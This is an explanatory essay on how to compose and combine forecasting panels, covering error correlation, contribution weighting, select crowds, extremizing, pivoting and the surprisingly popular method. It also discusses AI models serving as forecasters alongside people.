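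*The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) works out the best membership for a panel whose members may be biased. It also covers errors that correlate with the outcome, as happens when forecasters are too cautious and underestimate most when the true figure is high. For large groups, it shows that diversity and accuracy trade off linearly, so the same gain in diversity offsets a given loss of accuracy however diverse the panel already is. The condition for a newcomer to improve the panel is also linear. On a panel of twenty, one point less of r makes up for 40 points more of the newcomer's own squared error, whether r falls from 50 to 49 or from 20 to 19.

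In 2014, Davis-Stober and colleagues defined a crowd as "wise" if its combined forecast has a smaller expected squared error than a member picked at random. They looked for the crowd with the largest gap between these two errors and found that it is the one whose members' judgments are as negatively correlated as possible, so the best judge to add is the one most different from the rest. But a crowd can also have a large gap because its members are less accurate. The all-A panel has an average individual error of 100 and a panel error of 62, a gap of 38. The mixed panel with a covariance of 50 has errors of 125 and 65, a gap of 60, so it is wiser by this standard even though its combined forecast is worse.

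Their re-analysis of a sports betting experiment has the same feature. The experimenters had manipulated the information given to bettors to bias them. The crowd's predictions were still better than the individuals', but not particularly accurate.

### Incentives that keep people different

A good mix of forecasters may not last, because members respond to how they are paid and to what they see others do. Hong, Page and Riolo (2012), in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, simulated this with 101 artificial forecasters. In each period, several yes-or-no facts determine whether an outcome is good or bad. Each forecaster follows only some of the facts, since each one costs something to follow, and learns from experience how to predict the outcome from them. The group's forecast is the majority vote.

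Hong and colleagues varied how forecasters were rewarded and how they could change their models. Under individual incentives, a correct forecast earned 1. Under market incentives, the correct forecasters divided a fixed pool, so being right earned more when most others were wrong. Each correct forecaster earned about 1.3 if 80 of the 101 were right, and about 5 if only 20 were. Some forecasters could only try out new facts on their own, while others could also copy somebody who had earned more.

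With five equally important facts, the majority was right this often:

| | Individual incentives | Market incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 87.4 percent | 96.4 percent |
| Copying allowed | 84.8 percent | 95.4 percent |

The average forecaster was right about 69 percent of the time in all four cases, so the groups differed only in how their members distributed their attention. Copying makes a fact that happens to be popular even more popular, though that fact predicts no better than the others. Market incentives instead draw forecasters to neglected facts, because using one lets a forecaster be right when few others are.

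Diversity reduced individual accuracy more when one of four facts mattered most. Someone who looks only at that fact is right 87.5 percent of the time, and in three of the four cases most forecasters did so. The group then did no better than any one of them. With market incentives and no copying, average individual accuracy fell to 78.9 percent, while the majority's rose only to 88.2 percent. The majority would always have been right if, say, 40 percent had looked at the main fact and 20 percent at each of the others. But Hong and colleagues calculate that, when each forecaster follows a single fact, market incentives draw only about 28 percent away from the main one in equilibrium. A majority still follows it, so the group is wrong whenever that fact is misleading.

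Over 200 runs with nine facts of random importance, group accuracy rose with diversity across all four cases, while individual accuracy fell. Hong and colleagues write that their cases produced too little diversity, but that other incentives could produce too much.

A forecasting panel whose members are scored individually and can read each other's reasoning resembles the case with the least accurate group. Copying the market incentives would create a different problem. A forecaster may do best by predicting the less likely outcome, since it pays more, so the organiser can no longer read the answer as a belief. *Forecast combinations* reports a related result for contests in which only the winner gets a prize, where the best strategy is to exaggerate one's private information and play down what everybody knows. The exaggeration makes the simple average more accurate, which suits an organiser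 who wants only the average but not one who also publishes the individual forecasts, as organisers of panels on AI risk often do.

Letting members help choose new members can also leave a panel less accurate than it could be. *Informational Diversity and Affinity Bias in Team Growth Dynamics* (Heidari, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) models a team that wants accurate predictions but also dislikes disagreement. The team admits a candidate only if that improves the weighted combination of accuracy and agreement. Any intermediate weight on agreement can keep the team from reaching its most accurate mix. A team that starts fairly balanced moves towards that mix but may stop partway, while a lopsided one can keep adding members of its majority to outweigh the rest. This happens even though the model's teams know exactly how much accuracy each candidate would add. An organiser therefore has a reason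 to fix the panel's proportions in advance instead of asking the first panelists to suggest colleagues.

### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations treat the covariances as known. A panel of twenty has 20 variances and 190 covariances. Sorting people into two types is appealing largely because it reduces these to five numbers, but whether mixing helps still depends heavily on the covariance between the types. The values of 20 and 50 in the example correspond to error correlations of 0.16 and 0.41. With 30 resolved questions, the standard error of such a correlation for one pair of forecasters is about 0.16, so there might not be enough data to tell whether mixing would help or hurt.

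Types may not last either. If the type A and type B forecasters start reading the same newsletters and the covariance between them rises from 20 to 60, the mixed panel's expected squared error rises from 50 to 70, which is higher than the original type A panel's. Whether economists and computer scientists form types at all is an empirical question. Broomell and Budescu's model suggests that what people look at matters more than how they weigh it. They asked 16 self-described baseball experts, in four groups, to value players from a few statistics. Two of the groups saw four statistics each. The experts' valuations had a correlation of 0.77 in the group whose statistics had an average correlation of 0.49, and 0.88 in the group whose statistics had a correlation of 0.74. The groups were tiny, and these are again correlations between estimates, but the result favours recruiting people who use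 different evidence over people with different job titles.

The calculations so far also assume that everyone counts equally. Unequal weights can make a mixed panel worthwhile when plain averaging would not. When the covariance between types is 50, the even split has an expected squared error of 65, compared with 62 for the all-A panel, but giving the type A average 77 percent of the weight reduces the mixed panel's error to 60.7. If the covariance were 70, the best weights would be 130 percent for type A and minus 30 percent for type B, because the organiser would be using type B's forecasts to detect and subtract an error that both types share. *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, a chapter of an online course on forecasting, notes that the standard formula for optimal weights can give negative ones.

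Few organisers would trust a negative weight estimated from 30 questions, and rightly so. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* offers one explanation of why simple methods perform so well in practice, which is that estimating skill and correlations introduces errors. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, point out that this explains the success of plain averages only if optimal weights would be only slightly more accurate even without those errors. In the example with a covariance of 20, adding the type B forecasters reduces the panel's error from 62 to 50, and using the best weights reduces it further to 47.9.

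## Choosing forecasters by how their past errors correlate

An organiser who has scored past forecasts can use them to estimate whose errors will differ, rather than guessing from job titles. Researchers have used such records to build panels in different ways and check which would have forecast best. The most developed method is the contribution-weighted model in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014).

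### Contribution weighting

The organiser scores the panel's mean forecast on every resolved question, then removes one member, recalculates the mean and scores it again. The average difference between the two scores, over the questions that member answered, is the member's contribution. It is positive if the mean was more accurate with the member than without. After repeating this for everyone, the organiser drops all members whose contribution isn't positive and weights the rest in proportion to their contributions. The forecast for the next question is the weighted mean.

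Suppose three panelists have each forecast two events, of which the first didn't happen and the second did.

| Panelist | First event | Second event | Average Brier score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 percent | 90 percent | 0.185 | −0.002 |
| Ben | 60 percent | 90 percent | 0.185 | −0.002 |
| Cleo | 10 percent | 35 percent | 0.216 | +0.051 |

The mean of all three has an average Brier score of 0.134, and without Cleo it would be 0.185. Cleo is the least accurate of the three, but she is the only one with a positive contribution because she does well on the event that the other two get wrong. A contribution therefore reflects both accuracy and covariance. It is positive when the previous section's condition for a useful newcomer holds on the resolved questions.

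The example also shows a weakness in the method. Ana and Ben gave identical forecasts, so either could be dropped as long as the other stayed. But the method drops both and relies on Cleo alone, whose score of 0.216 is much worse than the plain mean's. Although the method is unlikely to leave only one forecaster from a crowd of hundreds, a person's contribution always depends on who else was in the crowd.

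### Results against equal weights and accuracy weights

Budescu and Chen first tried the method on a public website where 1,233 volunteers forecast 104 yes-or-no events in politics, business, military affairs and other fields between July 2010 and January 2012. They calculated contributions for the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions, 220 of whom had positive contributions. They predicted each event using weights based on the other 103. The results, converted from their 100-point scale to Brier scores, were as follows.

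| Method | People used | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 220 | 0.117 |
| Plain mean of the positive contributors | 220 | 0.135 |
| Plain mean | 420 | 0.163 |
| Accuracy weights, most accurate people only | 220 | 0.199 |
| Accuracy weights, everyone | 420 | 0.227 |

Contribution weights reduced the plain mean's error by 28 percent. About 60 percent of that gain came from leaving people out, and the rest from weighting the remaining people unequally. In a stricter test on 90 later events, Budescu and Chen recalculated the weights as each event resolved, using only earlier events. The average Brier score fell from 0.164 to 0.121, and the weighted forecast beat the plain mean on 71 of the 90 events. Economic events were the exception, with the score rising from 0.163 to 0.214, although there were only 16 such questions.

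It is harder to interpret why accuracy weights performed poorly. Volunteers chose which events to forecast, and the 420 had answered an average of 23 each. Someone who picked easy questions would have a good Brier score without being a good forecaster. Contribution corrects for this by comparing two forecasts of the same event, one made with the person and one without. So its advantage over raw accuracy may come largely from adjusting for difficulty, and only partly from finding people whose errors differ. A fairer comparison would have used each person's accuracy relative to others on the same questions.

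Budescu and Chen's second study avoids the problem of self-chosen questions. It used professional economists' forecasts from 1999 to 2011 in the European Central Bank's quarterly survey, where they assign probabilities to ranges of inflation and economic growth. On the study's 100-point scale, an economist who gave each of seven ranges the same probability would score 57.2. For inflation, the plain mean scored 57.9 and the contribution-weighted mean 61.0. For growth, weighting raised the score from 53.4 to 54.5, which was still worse than giving every range the same probability.

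The inflation forecasts also provide the most direct evidence that an inaccurate forecaster can be useful. Of 76 economists with at least ten forecasts, 15 scored worse than the equal-probability answer on average but still made small positive contributions, mostly in particular periods. Another 20 were accurate and contributed positively 92 percent of the time, so most of the people worth keeping were good forecasters. The second study didn't test accuracy weights, so it can't show how much the 15 inaccurate economists would have added to a panel picked for accuracy.

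Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) applied the model to a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament. According to slides on the method from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that identified the first superforecasters, the model again beat weights based on past individual accuracy and works best when forecasters have had training or have worked in teams. Training and teamwork can both increase skill, which fits the idea that contribution weights mainly identify good forecasters.

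### Select crowds

A simpler approach is to rank people by past accuracy and average the forecasts of the top few. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) call such a group a select crowd in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*. According to Budescu and Chen, that paper found that averaging three to six well-chosen experts can do as well as averaging everybody. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014), in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, similarly found that small groups chosen for past success beat the larger crowd in fantasy football, in which players pick real footballers and earn points from their performances.

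Neither selection method accounts for how forecasters' errors correlate. Either can still work well, because combining even a few forecasts removes much of the random error, and leaving out weak forecasters lowers the average individual error. But the top five may rank highly because they share one forecasting method, in which case they would fail together when it stops working.

Choosing by contribution gives a small crowd some protection against this. In the inflation data, Budescu and Chen got their best result from a plain mean of the top six contributors, which scored 62.6. Its error was about 11 percent lower than that of the full panel's mean. With fewer than three contributors, the forecast was worse than the full panel's. They found the best size by trying every size on the same data, so an organiser who fixed it at six beforehand should expect a smaller gain.

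### Economists with different methods

An organiser without a long record of individual errors might choose forecasters by method instead. In *Forecaster Diversity and the Benefits of Combining Forecasts*, Batchelor and Dua (1995) studied economists on the Blue Chip panel, a monthly survey of American forecasters. They knew which economic theories and forecasting techniques each economist relied on. Averaging forecasts tended to help more when the forecasters differed in theory or technique.

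This result is more relevant to organisers of AI panels than any result about anonymous contributors, because it concerns a difference they can see before recruiting. But the economists chose their own theories. An economist with unusual views may also have better data or more experience, and combining any forecaster with a more accurate one produces a gain whether or not their theories differ. Keynesians and monetarists, who disagree about what drives the economy, may also have differed more in their forecasts in the 1980s than they would now. Even with many monthly forecasts, a few recessions and oil shocks can determine which pairs of economists appear to have errors that offset each other.

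Herding also makes such records harder to interpret. Blue Chip publishes its members' forecasts by name every month, so each member can see last month's average before answering again. If members move towards that average, their errors become more alike and the new average loses information that some of them had. But errors also become more alike when an event surprises everyone, or when new evidence persuades everyone at once. It is hard to separate these causes using only final forecasts. For choosing a panel, it is better to collect each member's first answer before anyone has seen the others'.

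### Why a plain mean often beats optimal weights

With a full set of variances and covariances, an organiser could calculate the weights that minimise the panel's expected squared error. In practice, equal weights are often more accurate, a result economists call the forecast combination puzzle. The estimation errors mentioned earlier explain most of this result.

Take the ten type A and ten type B forecasters from the previous section, with a covariance of 50 between types. Their plain mean has an expected squared error of 65, and the best possible weights would reduce it to 60.7. Suppose the organiser instead chooses the weights that would have given the smallest squared error on T resolved questions. If the errors are unbiased, normally distributed and independent from one question to the next, the expected squared error on a new question is

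60.7 × (1 + 19/(T − 20)).

The 19 is the number of weights to estimate, since the weights must add up to one and the other 19 determine the twentieth. With 38 resolved questions, the expected squared error is about 125, nearly twice that of the plain mean and worse than the 100 expected from a single type A forecaster. The estimated weights beat the plain mean only after about 290 questions.

An organiser can avoid most of this added error by giving everyone of the same type the same weight, so that only the division of weight between types has to be estimated. The expected squared error is then 60.7 × (1 + 1/(T − 2)), which is 62.4 with 38 questions, slightly lower than the plain mean's. This works only if the types are real and the organiser knows who belongs to which.

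Contribution weighting, another compromise, uses one number per person and never gives anyone a negative weight, so it avoids the extreme combinations of weights that least squares can produce from a short record. But when Budescu and Chen narrowed the inflation panel to fewer than 16 top contributors, equal weights did better than contribution weights. Their results favour using forecasters' records mainly to decide whom to leave out.

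### How uncertain a measured correlation is

Suppose two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6 on 38 questions, the number scored so far from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest between domain experts and superforecasters. If the questions are independent, the standard error is roughly

(1 − 0.6²)/√37 ≈ 0.1.

The 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from about 0.35 to 0.77. By the earlier measure, even the largest panel is equivalent to at most 2.9 independent experts if the correlation is 0.35, and at most 1.3 if it is 0.77. So 38 questions are too few for an organiser to tell whether a third and fourth person of the same kind are worth recruiting.

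Questions about AI are also rarely independent. One unexpectedly strong model can settle questions about coding, mathematics and company revenue in the same month, and everyone who expected slower progress misses all three. If the 38 questions contain only as much information as ten independent ones, the standard error doubles to about 0.2.

Searching for the least correlated pair makes matters worse. Twenty forecasters form 190 pairs. Even if every pair's errors had a true correlation of 0.6, the lowest of the 190 estimates from 38 questions would typically be around 0.3. An organiser who recruited that pair for its complementary errors would be misled by chance. Organisers can guard against this by choosing people on one set of questions and testing the choice on another.

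On yes-or-no questions, forecasters' errors can correlate even when their misjudgments are independent, because every error is measured against the same outcome. If each event has a true probability of 50 percent and two forecasters misjudge it independently, typically by 20 points, the correlation between their errors is 0.86. Both forecasts look far too high whenever an event fails to happen and far too low whenever it happens. Recruiting different forecasters can't remove this part of the correlation. Correlations from different sets of questions therefore aren't comparable, and a high one doesn't by itself prove that forecasters share assumptions.

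### AI systems as panel members

AI systems can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon, so it is much easier to build a track record for them than for professors. They are also accurate enough to be worth recruiting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the best models are probably now as accurate as elite human forecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It argues that top systems may be repackaging market prices, citing an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. A model that nearly copies the market adds almost nothing to a panel that already includes a market forecast, however accurate the model is.

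Models from rival companies also make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from research on other questions, so the comparison is unreliable. Part of the 0.77 also comes from the questions having yes-or-no outcomes. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points depending on the model, which is clearer evidence of shared error.

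The three models in that comparison are now old. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) studied newer ones: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained on forecasting questions. All received the same kind of research material and answered 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The researchers, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, scored all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts per question among the models, with at most three from any one model.

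The best team used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Aitchison and colleagues tested how replaceable each member was by excluding it and looking for the best team without it. Their score gives 0 points for always answering 50 percent and 100 for perfect foresight. It fell by 1.7 points without Grok, by 0.6 without the specially trained model, and by less than 0.1 without GPT-5 or without Gemini. Grok was only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. Like Ana and Ben, GPT-5 and Gemini were each dispensable because the other was on the team.

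Aitchison and colleagues measured how far apart the models' probabilities were, not how their errors correlated. For models of similar accuracy, as these were, the two measures are nearly equivalent, because the difference between two forecasts of one event equals the difference between their errors. The larger problem is that the researchers used the same 113 questions to pick the best of 101 teams and to measure its advantage, without confidence intervals. Some of Grok's apparent value may be luck, and a margin of 1.7 points could shrink on new questions. The researchers treat the ranking as more reliable than the sizes of the differences.

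A cleaner test of selection comes from Metaculus's tournaments for forecasting bots, programs that usually combine a language model with automated news searches. In spring 2026, Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on one set of questions, then compared their combined forecasts on 99 other questions with those of ten professional forecasters. Teams of up to about ten bots performed similarly well, and larger teams did worse. For summer 2026, Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, a statistical tie, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. The full team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 11 percent lower than the professionals did, and the top ten about 0.3 percent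 lower.

Adding 264 bots thus made the panel much worse. This is strong evidence for leaving out weak forecasters but little evidence about diversity, because Metaculus chose the ten for accuracy, not for differing errors. The ten may not even have been very varied. In a survey after the spring tournament, all of the ten highest-placed bot makers who replied were using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later version. The full field was also less varied than its size suggests, since more than a third of the spring bots were Metaculus's own and nearly all of these ran the same prompt on different language models. One outside developer did include a model, Grok, for its low correlation with the others. That developer's bot came eleventh of 173, the highest place for a bot with public code, but we can't tell from its rank how much Grok helped.

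Asking one model to play many experts is cheaper than using several models, but it doesn't seem to produce different errors. In *Prompting for Policy*, a model's forecasts under 2,368 economic personas were almost identical to one another and no more accurate than 100 forecasts it made without a persona. The typical errors of the two sets differed by 0.01 percentage points, well within chance.

The personas in that experiment were likely to agree because they all received the same press release and economic data, and because the selection procedure had discarded biographies that expressed opinions. One discarded biography described a technologist who doubted that information technology raises economic growth, the kind of person an organiser of a mixed AI panel might invite. An earlier experiment by Hansen and colleagues, which modelled its personas on real members of the American forecasting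 survey, found that removing the personas made the forecasts less accurate. Still, a model given the same information 2,368 times is unlikely to reach different conclusions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that tests of AI panels report how much evidence the members share as well as which models they use.

Human and AI forecasts might also become more alike if people consult the models before answering. Spiro tested this on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards those of the models, but once he accounted for movement towards the true outcome, the models' additional influence was indistinguishable from zero. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated and covered only the first months after the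 release. An error correlation between people and models measured in 2023 could be badly out of date in 2026.

### From other subjects to AI

Most of these questions weren't about AI. The volunteers forecast politics and military affairs, the economists forecast inflation and growth, and AI was one of 17 subject categories in the Metaculus tournaments. In Budescu and Chen's first study, forecasters' contributions in politics, policy and military affairs were correlated, so a good record in one is some evidence of how someone will do in the others. The economists' records transferred less well. Although the same economists forecast inflation and growth in the same survey, 41 percent of them had a positive contribution for one and not for the other. A panelist who corrected a crowd's errors about elections may therefore be no help on AI benchmarks, and someone who helps with benchmarks may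 be no help on AI's effect on wages. Organisers need resolved questions of each kind before they can choose people this way.

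## How the combining rule uses or discards disagreement

An organiser can recruit people with a minority view and then lose that view when combining the forecasts. Suppose nine forecasters give an event a 20 percent chance and two give it 90 percent. The median is the sixth of the eleven forecasts in order of size, so it is 20 percent, the same as it would be without the two dissenters. It would still be 20 percent if they had said 21 or 99, and the organiser would need nine dissenters instead of two to change it. The mean is 33 percent. A trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme forecasts at both ends before averaging, is 28 percent if the organiser drops one forecast from each end and 20 percent if the organiser drops two from each end.

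The median makes sense if outlying forecasts are mostly mistakes, such as typing 90 instead of 9, because it ignores how far they lie from the middle. The mean suits a panel whose dissenters are as likely as anyone else to have useful information. Trimming makes sense if the few most extreme forecasts are unreliable and the rest are sound, but on a deliberately mixed panel the extreme forecasts may come from the people the organiser set out to recruit. In this example, the mean has the better expected Brier score if the event's real chance is above about 26 percent, and the median does if it is below.

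Experiments don't settle whether the median or the mean is the better rule. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) combined the first thirty forecasts on each question from a forecasting tournament, and the median generally did better. But in *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), Rilling compared the two rules across twelve experiments, and the mean did better in ten. The median fell furthest behind in two experiments on biased coins in which only some participants had seen extra flips, where its typical error was 10 and 14 percent larger than the mean's. An organiser who recruits people with unusual knowledge is trying to create this kind of uneven knowledge. Even so, according to *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an older forum post, Metaculus used a median weighted towards recent forecasts for its community prediction.

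A better combining rule can make a panel much more accurate without changing its members. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, the plain mean scored 0.331 across 54 questions, on a version of the Brier score where chance scored 0.465. The platform's full algorithm lowered this to 0.245. Averaging only the most recent 30 percent of forecasts lowered it to 0.276, so much of the gain probably came from dropping stale forecasts.

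### Extremizing and partial information

The mean of a panel's forecasts can never be more confident than the panel's most confident forecast. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, argue that the best combined forecast often should be more confident than any individual one, because people with different evidence know more together than any of them knows alone.

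In one example, a basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and flips it, and it lands heads. A two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads, so the odds that the coin is two-headed rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 2/3. If two forecasters both saw this flip, their combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips of the same coin, both heads, the odds double twice, to 4:1, and the combined forecast should be 4/5. Each forecaster says 2/3 in either case, so the organiser can't tell from their answers whether the combined forecast should be 2/3 or 4/5.

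Moving an average forecast closer to 0 or 1 is called extremizing. Satopää and colleagues' model shows how far to go. It treats the evidence as a pool of small items for and against the event, which happens if the items in favour outweigh the others. Each of N forecasters sees a share δ of the pool, and any two have a fraction λ of their evidence in common. The organiser converts each probability to a position on the normal curve (70 percent becomes 0.52), averages the positions, and multiplies the result by

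γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ).

The formula for γ is Clemen and Winkler's formula for counting independent experts, with overlap in place of error correlation. For example, five forecasters might each see a tenth of the evidence and all forecast 70 percent.

| Evidence that any two forecasters share | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| All of it | 70 percent |
| Half | 82 percent |
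| A fifth | 95 percent |
| None | 99.98 percent |

Satopää and colleagues tested the model on 123 geopolitical questions answered by 44 superforecasters, using the forecasts themselves to estimate how much the forecasters' information overlapped. The model's Brier score was 0.123, about 7 percent lower than the plain mean's 0.132. They note that teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremizing because the members are well informed and share what they know. A panel of strangers from different fields should need more if its members used different evidence.

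A simpler method raises the odds to a fixed power. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) uses a power of 2.5, which had worked well in an earlier study of international events. With that power, the mean of the eleven forecasts becomes 14 percent, which is lower than any member's forecast. Without the two dissenters the result would be 3 percent, so they still affect it, but extremizing moves the combined forecast away from their view. That is reasonable only if the other nine reached 20 percent in different ways. If they all read the same report, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

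Extremizing forecasts that rest on the same evidence can make them score worse than a guess of 50 percent. If both forecasters in the coin example saw the same flip, extremizing with a power of 2.5 moves their forecast from 67 to 85 percent. The expected Brier score rises from 0.222 to 0.256, slightly worse than the 0.25 from guessing 50 percent.

Extremizing, which pushes the average away from 50 percent, can also move the forecast in the wrong direction. In *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, Peker and Wilkening (2022) consider a panel whose shared evidence suggests 70 percent but whose members' private evidence brings their average down to 60. Extremizing with a power of 2.5 raises the average to 73 percent, even though the private evidence pointed down. Peker and Wilkening instead move the average away from the shared starting point, which with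 the same strength gives 44 percent. They estimate that starting point by asking forecasters what they expect others to say.

### Pivoting

In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), Palley and Soll use the same kind of question to correct an average forecast that gives shared evidence too much weight. Each member gives a forecast and a guess at the average of everyone else's. Members don't know one another's private evidence, so their guesses stay closer to what the shared evidence suggests. The organiser measures the gap between the average guess and the average forecast, then moves the average forecast further from the average guess. Palley and Soll call this pivoting.

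Suppose a large panel forecasts a model's score on a new test, and the score turns out to be 80. Published results suggest 60. Half the members know nothing else, so they forecast 60 and expect the others to average 60 too. The other half have also run their own tests, which average 80. They weight these equally with the published results and forecast 70 on average. They know that half the panel has no private tests, so they guess that the others will average 62.5. The panel's average forecast is therefore 65, and its average guess of the others' forecasts is 61.25, a gap of 3.75.

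| Rule | Calculation | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 65 | 65 |
| Minimal pivot | 65 + 3.75 | 68.75 |
| Neutral pivot | 65 + 2 × 3.75 | 72.5 |
| Ideal pivot | 65 + 4 × 3.75 | 80 |

The ideal multiple is 1/(pw), where p is the share of members with private evidence and w is the weight they give it. Both are one half here, but an organiser wouldn't normally know either. Palley and Soll's minimal pivot uses a multiple of 1, the smallest the formula allows. Rilling proves that in large panels fitting the model, any multiple up to 2 gives an expected squared error no higher than the mean's, and proposes 2 as the default.

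The neutral pivot beat the mean in all twelve of Rilling's experiments. The typical error fell from 419 to 382 on calorie counts and from 0.319 to 0.238 on the easiest trivia questions. The only future events predicted were basketball games, where the gains were small. The error fell from 0.434 to 0.431 in one round of a college tournament and from 0.436 to 0.423 in a later round, though the difference in the later round could have been due to chance.

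Pivoting may be least useful for questions about AI catastrophes, which many forecasters consider very unlikely. In a coin experiment, Palley and Soll found that pivoting helped most when the true probability was near 50 percent and less when it was near 0 or 100. It can also produce impossible probabilities. If the average forecast is 2 percent and forecasters guess, on average, that others will say 5 percent, the minimal pivot is minus 1 percent, which the organiser must round up to zero.

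Martinie and colleagues instead use the guesses to weight members. Each member's weight is the distance between their own forecast and their guess about the others, since a large distance suggests private evidence. On 500 true-or-false statements from school science, this method followed by extremizing beat the plain mean by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, while the minimal pivot beat the plain mean by about 2.4.

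Suppose that in the panel of eleven, the nine expect the others to average 25 percent and the two dissenters expect 30. The minimal pivot is then 40 percent, the neutral pivot 46, and Martinie and colleagues' weighted mean 71 before extremizing. The median is 20 and the extremized mean 14, so an organiser's choice among these rules can move the same panel's forecast from 14 to 71 percent.

### The surprisingly popular answer

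For yes-or-no questions, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that more people give than the panel expected. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, illustrate this with the question of whether Reno, Nevada, lies east or west of Los Angeles. Suppose 30 percent of people correctly say west and expect 15 percent of others to agree. The other 70 percent say east and expect 10 percent to say west. On average, the panel expects 11.5 percent to say west (0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 10). Because 30 percent actually do, the method picks west, even though most people said east.

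The "surprisingly popular" method picks the answer that gets more votes than respondents predicted. It works because people who know an uncommon fact often also know the common mistake, while those who make the mistake rarely suspect they are wrong. On 490 questions with known answers, Prelec and colleagues found that the method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 percent for questions about state capitals and 14 percent for general knowledge.

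Rutchick and colleagues found much smaller gains for future events. This table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight for comparison.

| Events | Forecasters | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9 | 51.4 | 62.0 |
| 216 football games | Best on a knowledge test | 59.0 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
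| 110 election races | All online workers | 79.1 | 80.0 | 86.4 |
| 110 election races | Best on a knowledge test | 79.6 | 82.7 | 86.4 |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9 | 67.3 | 68.2 |

The advantage among knowledgeable forecasters is consistent but amounts to only a few events in each study. An earlier test on a full football season found no clear advantage. Lee, Danileiko and Vi's *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”* fixes a coding error and reports 170 correct predictions out of 256, about the same as a simple majority. In one game, the panel expected 20 percent of forecasters to pick the Cleveland Browns, and 22 percent did. Because the Browns got more votes than expected, the method picked them, and they lost.

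A forecaster may know an obscure fact about a state capital, but nobody yet knows who will win next week's game. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method can find only the answer best supported by the evidence people have, and that this answer may be wrong.

### What these methods need from AI questions

Both pivoting and the surprisingly popular method require panelists to predict one another's answers. An AI survey can ask for this, as *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did when it had experts predict their group's median answer on how likely digital minds are by 2040. But members of a deliberately mixed panel may have little idea what the others think. If the average forecast is 10 percent and everybody, for lack of a better idea, guesses that the others will average 50 percent, the minimal pivot is minus 30 percent.

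In a mixed panel, unlike a random crowd, the organiser decides how common each view is. If two of eleven members (18 percent) dissent and the members expected 10 percent, the surprisingly popular method picks the dissenters' answer, even though the organiser may just have invited one more skeptic than usual. Telling members the panel's make-up before they guess how many will dissent would reduce this error.

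If members read the question differently, a gap between their own forecasts and their guesses about others' forecasts may reflect those different readings instead of private evidence. Prelec and colleagues also warn that someone who cares about the result could make a favoured answer look surprisingly popular by predicting fewer votes for it than they really expect. They suggest a scoring system that rewards honest answers.

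All of these methods can produce a forecast without past outcomes, but organisers need outcomes to check whether a method works on AI questions. Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on near-term milestones, which would provide those outcomes if the questions resolve clearly. *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms* (König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of combining rules, gives little reason to trust an untested rule. In the study, 129 research teams submitted rules for combining 1,182 people's forecasts on economics, politics, climate and sports. The share of rules that beat the mean and median varied by subject, and no feature of the rules consistently explained their accuracy. The main exception was learning from past outcomes, which helped in politics and climate.

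### Publishing more than one number

Anyone betting on a single event needs one probability. Eleven forecasts of 33 percent have about the same mean as nine forecasts of 20 percent and two of 90 percent, so both panels justify the same bet. But a reader who can postpone the decision should treat the split panel differently and find out why two people are so confident, since their explanation could change the probability substantially.

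Separate group forecasts are most useful when the organiser chose the size of each group. If equal numbers of panellists had forecast 20 and 90 percent, the mean would have been 55 instead of 33, without anyone changing their mind. If the organiser publishes both groups' forecasts, readers can decide how much weight each deserves. But each group needs to be large enough to give a stable forecast. *Futures with Digital Minds* had only seven forecasting experts and four non-experts, and one person can easily shift the median of four.

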